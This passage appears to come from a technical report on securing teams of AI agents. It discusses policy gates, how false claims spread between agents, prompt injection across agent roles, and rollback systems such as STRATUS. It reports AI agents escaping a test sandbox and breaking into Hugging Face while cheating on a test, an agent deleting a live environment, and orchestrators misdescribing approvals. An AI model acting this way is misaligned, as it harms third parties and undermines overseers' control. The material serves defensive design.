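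| Orchestrator | The defender's verdict | Whether the defender confirmed every claim that the fixer is about to receive |
| Fixer | A request for a repair | The rule or page itself, and whether the change would widen access or stop a working service |

The defender's check is the most important, but repeating the finder's test is not always enough. In the payment case, the defender would get the same result, because the page does send card details to the new address. The finder misinterpreted that result, and the defender can discover the mistake only by comparing the address with the payment company's list. The defender also can't tell from logs whether a delivery partner should see orders. The owner decides that, so the defender needs the owner's record of the decision.

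The orchestrator's check is easy to get wrong. If a report contains both a real fault and the invented request for partner access, the defender may confirm the fault, and the orchestrator may then mark the whole report as confirmed. Passing on each claim separately, with its own verdict, would prevent this.

The fixer has the last chance to stop a harmful change. It may not be able to identify the shop's partners, but it can detect that a supposed security repair gives an account more access than before. Ordinary software could also detect this and block the change until the owner approves it. A mistaken shutdown is harder to detect because taking a page offline is sometimes the right response to a leak.

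### Why a policy gate needs trustworthy inputs

A policy gate applies its rules to whatever data it receives. Suppose the shop's gate lets the fixer take a page offline when a finding is critical. If the gate reads the severity from the finder's report, a report that falsely rates a finding as critical satisfies the rule, and a correctly working gate allows the shutdown.

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, addresses this with a rule about evidence. The gate may allow an action only on the basis of attested attributes, which come from a component other than the acting agent or carry that component's signature. Self-declared attributes, such as the agent's plan or justification, can only make the decision stricter, because a compromised agent can write whatever it likes.

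In Goujon's example, an agent wants to offer a discount. The gate takes the maximum discount from a signed policy and checks that its information about the situation is correctly signed and less than 60 seconds old. The agent also reports a score for how well its plan aligns with its goals. A score below 0.85 lowers the maximum discount, while a high score leaves it unchanged. A missing score counts as low, so the agent gains nothing by leaving it out. Under the same rule, the shop's gate would ignore the fixer's assurance that a new access rule is safe, but could send the change to the owner if the fixer expressed doubt.

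Read literally, Goujon's definition has a gap when applied to a team of agents. When the gate judges the fixer, the finder's report would count as attested because the finder is a different component. The finder's signature would prove who wrote the report, but not that the report is true. The shop therefore needs a narrower rule that requires evidence to come from a component that observed the fact directly and that the agents can't influence. For example, a small program could resend the finder's request, record the reply and sign the result.

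The rule also depends on the attesting components being intact, as Goujon acknowledges. The book presents a conceptual design without measurements. Even an intact component may not be enough. In the payment case, the program would correctly attest that card details went to an unfamiliar address, but the gate would also need the payment company's list of addresses, which somebody would have to keep up to date.

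### Four channels between agents

*When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of agent teams and classifies the points where influence passes from one agent to another. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats the same problem as a loss of isolation. It argues that agents should weigh each message as a limited contribution, and that the failure begins when they trust it by default. Four channels matter most in the shop.

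| Channel | How a false claim could travel | Why it is hard to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The defender treats the finder's recommendation as an instruction | The sender is a genuine member of the team |
| Shared memory | The case history lists the delivery partner as approved, and an agent relies on this weeks later | The entry survives after the owner has replaced the finder |
| Delegated authority | The fixer uses its own credential for a request that began with a stranger | Each handoff looks valid on its own |
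| Orchestrator | One misleading summary reaches every agent | The agents may have no other account of the task |

When agents act on delegated authority, they lose track of where a request came from. Yang and colleagues analyse an attack in which outside material passes through several trusted agents until it reaches one that can run code or send email. Each agent accepts a plausible task from another legitimate agent, and the violation becomes clear only when someone traces the request back to its source. OpenAI advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting. The shop's orchestrator could attach the original source to each claim, so that the fixer would read "from a customer's note" instead of "from the defender".

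False claims in shared memory are especially hard to undo. Yang and colleagues stress that stopping a compromise from spreading does not repair what it has already changed, and they find that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention. After discovering the false note, the shop's owner would have to restore the access rule, correct the case history, cancel any accounts the fixer created for the partner and review decisions that relied on the note.

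The earlier calculation showed how much power an orchestrator gains by holding every agent's keys, but one that only passes messages can also be dangerous because it controls what the other agents read. It could tell the fixer that the defender has approved a change when the defender has never seen it. To prevent this, the executor could accept only approvals that carry the defender's signature and the hash of the exact change. The orchestrator could still withhold or misdescribe a finding.

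### How far errors spread

Measurements of how errors spread differ greatly, partly because researchers count different things. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, counted the agents that came to rely on a false claim. They built teams with six popular frameworks and planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice. Some of these teams included a reviewer or a quality checker.

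In the two frameworks with a central manager, the error reached every agent when it began with the manager, but only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other when it began with a worker.

Xie and colleagues' model of the process shows why repetition matters. Suppose that in each round, a colleague who repeats a claim persuades an agent with probability β, and that n colleagues do so independently. The chance that the agent adopts the claim in that round is

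1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

In teams where all the agents talk to each other, the researchers estimated β at 0.37. At that value, one colleague would persuade an agent 37% of the time, and three would persuade it 75% of the time. In the shop, the fixer might hear about the delivery partner from the finder, the defender and the orchestrator, even though all three are repeating one customer's note. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the same danger, in which agents mistake repetition for evidence and agree on something false.

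In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims into the agents' messages and found that presentation also mattered. A claim stated on its own usually affected the final result in fewer than 12% of runs. When they presented it as company policy or an urgent security matter, it did so in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in the sixth. A team of security agents could be particularly vulnerable because it routinely handles urgent security matters.

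Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured wrong answers instead. They introduced factual errors into six kinds of team answering questions based on several documents. When the error was in the input that the agents shared, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When the error was introduced at one agent, accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 points.

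These results are compatible with Xie and colleagues' findings, because an agent can repeat a false claim even when the team's final answer is right, and in Yu and colleagues' one-agent condition, the other agents' own inputs contained no planted error. The comparison supports giving the shop's defender direct access to the logs and the database, so that a false report is one bad source among several good ones. It also counts against relying on a single shared map of the organisation's systems, as Perception's agents do.

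The drop in accuracy also depended on the team's structure. With one model, a shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages directly, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that revised its work through feedback. The experiments tested three Qwen models on question answering, so the exact figures may not apply to security work.

Yu and colleagues also tried to identify which agent in a team was faulty. They were right 43% of the time when they chose the agent whose work had changed most, and 77% of the time when they allowed for errors that each agent had inherited from earlier ones. The shop's owner might likewise blame the fixer for a bad repair because its change did the damage, even though the error began with the finder.

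### What a central checker adds

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, compared team structures across 260 combinations of model, task and structure.

| Structure | Error amplification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Agents work separately and a program joins their results | 17.2 | 37.0% |
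| Agents debate as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Orchestrator, with some direct contact between agents | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Orchestrator only | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The 17.2 is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced, and not of how many times more tasks the team failed. Kim and colleagues estimate that failed tasks increased by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3, and the completion rates above imply an even smaller factor for the three structures in which agents communicated. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification had no significant effect on performance by itself.

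The ranking still makes sense, because the teams with the most amplification had nobody checking the results before a program combined them. The orchestrator did this checking in the teams that had one. A central agent is well placed to catch false claims, but Xie and colleagues found that an error starting with a central manager reached everyone. The shop's owner could reduce this risk by using an ordinary program as the orchestrator and leaving the checking to the defender, since text in a report can't change an ordinary program's routing rules.

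Xie and colleagues tested another defence, a layer of software that inspects messages between agents. It splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on those that follow from the confirmed claims and sends back those that conflict with them. Depending on the settings, it either investigates the rest or labels them unverified. The layer kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Its investigations rely partly on a language model's judgement, so they can be wrong. In the shop, the delivery partner's supposed need for access would stay labelled as unverified however many agents repeated it.

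None of these results shows that a divided team is easier to mislead than a single agent with every permission. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of attacks that could also affect a single agent, and only six made that comparison. A single agent that believed the customer's note could change the access rule immediately, while in a divided team the claim has to get past the defender first. Dividing the roles gives the shop more chances to stop a false claim, if the agents check it instead of just passing it on.

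### Dividing the Rule of Two among agents

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for limiting the damage from prompt injection, which developers can't yet reliably detect. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

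If a task requires all three properties, a person should supervise the agent, or some other reliable check should be in place. The rule works because the most serious attacks need all three. The attacker's instructions have to reach the agent, get access to something valuable and then have an effect.

A single agent in charge of the shop's security would have all three properties, since it would read customers' notes (A), see their addresses (B) and rewrite the access rules (C). Dividing the work seems to solve the problem, because each agent usually has only two. The finder reads strangers' text and sends requests to the website (A and C), although it also sees private data (B) whenever it discovers a leak. The defender reads visitors' text and private records but can't change anything (A and B). The fixer works on a sensitive database and can change it (B and C).

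The fixer then satisfies the wording of the rule only until it reads the finder's report. If the report includes the customer's note, the fixer is processing untrustworthy input and has all three properties. Starting the fixer in a fresh session would not help, because the note would be in the first message it read.

Meta's guidance supports this stricter interpretation. Meta recommends focusing on breaking the path from A through B to C, and in its example, a coding agent with properties B and C filters material by who wrote it. By that standard, the customer partly wrote the finder's report, whichever agent delivers it. Splitting the three properties among agents that freely pass text to each other therefore evades the rule.

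The split would satisfy the rule if nothing written by a stranger could reach the fixer. The finder could fill in a form instead of writing a report, selecting one of the shop's five access rules and marking it "too open" or "too strict". The form allows only ten messages, none of which mentions a delivery partner. A program would then repeat the test, and the fixer would work from the test result and the rule.

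An attacker who misled the finder could still influence which of the ten messages it sent. A "Too strict" message might lead the fixer to loosen a good rule, so the owner should approve those changes personally or remove that option. The form also leaves out useful details, such as which customers the fault affects, so the fixer would have to work these out itself. The owner could read the full report and decide what to pass on, but Meta warns that people may approve things blindly.

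Meta also cautions that the rule isn't enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes. In the payment case, no stranger had misled the finder, and it would have made the same mistake in a form as it did in the report. Only a check against the payment company's current addresses would have kept the page online.

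## Damage that one role can do alone

Even if the shop's owner separates the agents' permissions, enforces the separation, and has agents that make different mistakes and can't mislead one another, each agent can still do harm with the authority and skills its job requires. Real incidents involving a finder, a defender and a fixer cast doubt on the argument's first premise, that no agent can do serious harm this way. None of the organisations involved was running a divided team of agents, so whether dividing the roles would have helped is a matter of judgement.

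### A finder that left its test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a program to obtain a secret answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards that its products use. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but could install software through an internal service.

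According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found unknown weaknesses in that service, then used it to reach the internet and leave each other messages. They looked for the answers elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

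The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while trying to cheat on a test that was partly too hard for them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. The break-in gained them nothing, because most of the agents already had the right answer and were wrong to believe that the grader also checked how they had found it.

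These agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, so denying them a defender's or fixer's permissions would have made no difference. A finder is skilled at getting past boundaries, and it could use that skill on its own sandbox. The shop's owner might list "attack another company" as something no agent can do, even though the finder could do it alone by exploiting one unknown weakness.

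An independent defender limited the harm. Hugging Face's security team and its agents detected and stopped the intrusion. The company disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

A defender inside OpenAI might have acted sooner. OpenAI has software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

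The defender also needs the authority to stop the finder. One OpenAI team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand their significance. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The shop's defender could have a switch that cuts off the finder's network access, and only the owner could restore it. A false alarm would interrupt testing for a while.

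OpenAI also found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness could make its model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. Even so, if 10% of agents would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave five attacks in 5,000 runs.

### A defender that crashed the computers it protected

The security company CrowdStrike makes software that monitors customers' computers for attacks. Its faulty update of July 2024 shows how widely a defender's mistake can cause damage, although it involved no AI agent.

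CrowdStrike sent out the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had crashed more than eight million Windows devices, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports. Withdrawing it prevented new crashes but did not repair devices that had already crashed. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again.

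CrowdStrike's update was only supposed to help its software gather information about possible attacks. But the software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole computer. An owner who considers a defender harmless because it only observes would have overlooked this danger.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update template that defined 21 inputs when the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier tests had allowed any value in the 21st input, so the software had never had to read it. The new update required the software to read that input, and it crashed because the value wasn't there.

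CrowdStrike had checked the update with a separate program before release, but that program relied on the same false assumption as the update, that there would be 21 inputs, so it missed the fault. Separating the roles further would probably have made little difference, since another approver working from the same definition would have seen nothing wrong. Trying the update on a few real computers would very likely have exposed the fault.

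CrowdStrike already released new versions of its code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also stay a version or two behind. The faulty update skipped these stages because it was a type of content designed for rapid response. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected devices first and noticed the crashes before continuing, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million.

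After the incident, CrowdStrike began releasing this content in stages too, and gave customers control over when and where it arrives. If a customer uses that control, CrowdStrike and the customer must both act before an update is installed, which is a form of separation of duties. But the control doesn't help customers who accept every update automatically, and customers who wait a day don't have the update's protection against an attack that takes 85 minutes.

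### A fixer that deleted what it was repairing

In mid-December 2025, one of Amazon Web Services' tools for customers went down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*).

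Amazon called the report inaccurate and blamed misconfigured access controls. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It added that any developer tool could have caused the same problem.

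The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can choose a drastic repair through poor judgement and be able to carry it out because its role was badly configured. Amazon employees told the newspaper that the company treated AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them, with the same permissions. They also said the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which was normally required.

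Adding a separate finder and defender would have made no difference if the fixer could still delete the environment alone. Requiring approval for each change might have prevented the deletion. Reviewers often approve dangerous commands, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed, but a proposal to delete a live system is easier to spot than a subtle flaw in an access rule. Allowing the fixer to change the environment but not delete it would have helped even if nobody was paying attention.

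Amazon then introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If engineers review access once and the agent can then make changes freely, the rule is much weaker than one that requires approval of each change.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that it affected Amazon Web Services "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

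In March, Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) described a new approval rule in Amazon's retail business, but Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the recent retail outages involved such a tool, and none involved code written by AI. In that outage, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an out-of-date internal wiki. So an agent that can only give advice may still contribute to an outage if the person it advises has the permissions it lacks.

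### Keeping a mistake small

Because some harm needs only one role, the owner also needs controls that limit how much damage a single mistake can do.

| Control | How the shop could use it | What it does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The fixer's credential works only on the rule named in the finding | A bad version of that rule |
| Staged release | A new rule applies to 1% of customers first | Faults that nobody notices in the first stage |
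| Backups beyond the fixer's reach | Only the owner's credential can delete or overwrite backups | Data that strangers have already copied |
| Automatic reversal | The old rule returns if failed orders increase | Harm that does not affect the number of failed orders |

*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a repair system whose planning agent can propose only seven types of action. A policy gate checks each proposal and reports any limit it breaks, and the agent gets up to three attempts. A second agent then reviews the accepted plan. The agents can still choose a permitted action that is wrong for the situation.

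*Staged release.* Suppose the shop has 50,000 customers and first tries a new access rule on 500 of them. If the rule locks everyone out, the owner will soon find out. If it locks out only the one in 10,000 customers who have two accounts, the chance that the first stage includes any of them is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rule that lets customers see too much is even harder to catch, because few people will complain that they can see a stranger's order. The first stage should therefore include tests that try to read other people's data.

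If the backups require a credential that the fixer doesn't have, the fixer can't delete them along with the database, but restoring them still loses any changes made since the last backup. If the shop makes a backup at midnight and the fixer deletes the orders table at 6 p.m., the shop loses 18 hours of orders unless it also records them somewhere else.

### How STRATUS reverses a failed repair

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that repairs cloud services, with automatic reversal as its central safety rule. An ordinary program decides which agent runs next. The team has no finder because it responds to failures that are already happening.

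1. The detection agent notices a failure.
2. The diagnosis agent looks for the cause.
3. The mitigation agent plans a repair, records the state of the system and runs up to 20 commands.
4. The mitigation agent checks whether the system is worse than before. If it is, the undo agent restores the recorded state.
5. If the failure remains, the team tries another repair, up to a limit of nine retries.

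The detection and diagnosis agents can only read, so they correspond to the defender. The mitigation agent is the fixer. The undo agent currently uses no judgement. It works backwards through a list of changes and restores what each one altered.

To decide whether a repair made things worse, STRATUS calculates the severity of the failure:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

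The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that reflect how much each problem matters. A complete outage has infinite severity. STRATUS keeps a repair only if

severity after ≤ severity before

Suppose all the weights are 1 and a failure causes six alerts, three broken guarantees and one unhealthy machine. Its severity is then 10. STRATUS would keep a repair that lowered the severity to 7 and reverse one that raised it to 12.

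Under a rule that Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression, every repair must either leave severity no higher or be completely reversed. They prove that no series of repairs can then leave severity above its starting level, assuming that only one agent changes the system at a time, that reversal restores the earlier state exactly and that each repair has a limited number of commands. The proof also assumes that the system doesn't change while agents are only reading, although a real failure can spread by itself.

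The guarantee applies before and after a repair but not during it. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a bad repair raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before STRATUS restores it to 15. The other agents never see the higher values, but customers would experience the worse outage.

The measure can also miss the most important kind of harm. Suppose the shop's access rule wrongly blocks some customers, and the fixer opens the orders table to everyone. Failed requests stop, alerts clear and severity falls, so STRATUS would keep the change. The owner would have to add a test for exposed data to prevent this.

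STRATUS separates reading from writing, but it does not require a second agent to approve a repair. The mitigation agent chooses the repair, carries it out and decides whether to keep it. That may be enough for accidental mistakes, but an attacker who controlled the agent could make it skip undoing a bad repair. An owner concerned about this should have ordinary software measure severity and trigger the undo.

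### What undoing adds

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures. STRATUS solved nine when running on GPT-4o, and the next best agent solved six. They then removed parts of the retry system to measure what each contributed.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 1.2 minutes |
| Repeated attempts without undoing | 3 of 13 | 20.4 minutes |
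| Repeated attempts, undoing each failure | 9 of 13 | 13.5 minutes |

The exact rates are uncertain with so few problems, but the difference between three and nine is large. Failed repairs tend to leave the system harder to fix, so being able to undo them made the fixer more effective as well as limiting its mistakes.

On ITBench, another set of cloud failures, STRATUS solved nine of 18 repair problems, while the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%. This result is less convincing because in eight problems STRATUS succeeded by restarting failing components, which happened to remove the simulated fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not work for lasting faults, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

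### Actions that nobody can undo

STRATUS blocks actions known to be irreversible or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Kiro's reported repair might have been less disruptive if the old environment had stayed available until the new one worked.

Chen and colleagues admit that perfect reversal isn't always practical, and that their rules may miss some destructive actions. Some effects also occur outside the system. If the shop's fixer emails every customer saying their order is cancelled, restoring the database won't unsend the emails. The shop can only compensate by sending a correction, just as it could compensate for a mistaken card payment with a refund.

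Restoring an earlier state can even cause new harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes restores that repeat an action or revive authority that should have ended. Suppose the shop charges a customer at noon and dismisses an employee at 1 p.m. If the owner restores the morning's database, the shop may charge the customer again and the former employee's account may work again. As a remedy, the survey describes keeping a record of irreversible effects and consulting it when restoring. The shop would need to store that record outside the database, or the restore would erase it too.

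### Agents repairing cloud services in 2026

Newer tests use more realistic failures. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 problems in live cloud systems. The researchers, some of whom also built STRATUS, ran each agent on each problem three times without noise and three times with noise (brief disturbances unrelated to the main failure).

| Agent and model | Repaired, calm | Repaired, noise | Diagnosed and repaired, calm | Diagnosed and repaired, noise |
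|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 45.9% |

Without noise, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired the most failures, which Clark and colleagues attribute to its ability to undo a repair and try again. But it led Claude Code on the same model by only about eight runs out of 270, and Claude Code did much better with noise. Being able to undo a bad repair doesn't make up for working on the wrong problem. All the agents tended to pursue the first plausible fault they saw, and some ignored evidence of the real cause because it didn't fit their first diagnosis.

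Agents could sometimes repair a failure they had misdiagnosed. When the diagnosis was right, repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time, depending on the agent and the conditions. When it was wrong, they still succeeded 22% to 62% of the time, partly because the agent could see that the failure persisted and try something else. The shop's fixer could recover this way after misdiagnosing an outage, but it would see no such sign that a customer table was still exposed.

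The agents did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure. STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed and repaired the failure in 63.7% of calm runs on problems taken from earlier benchmarks, but in 17.9% on 13 problems of kinds those benchmarks lacked. The rate fell from 60.8% to 28.2% for Claude Code and from 57.8% to 15.4% for Codex. When the researchers simulated disk errors, STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

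Researchers have only recently begun to test safe recovery as a separate skill. *UndoBench* (2026) pairs 36 ordinary workflows with 36 faults that occur partway through, to separate an agent's ability to do a job from its ability to recover. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 tasks to check whether agents repaired real open-source applications safely as well as successfully. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) points out that earlier live tests present one fault at a time. Such a test would count a repair as a success even if it caused a different failure a week later.

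According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), most evidence for practices such as reversing agents' actions still comes from code repositories and test systems. *Always-On Agents* finds that researchers often describe ways to roll back an agent's actions but almost never measure how well they work, and that they have no agreed definition of a recovered agent. The shop's owner could define recovery as the point when every order is back, no customer has paid twice and no cancelled account works. To test this, the owner could have the fixer delete the orders table on a copy of the shop during a busy hour, then time the recovery.
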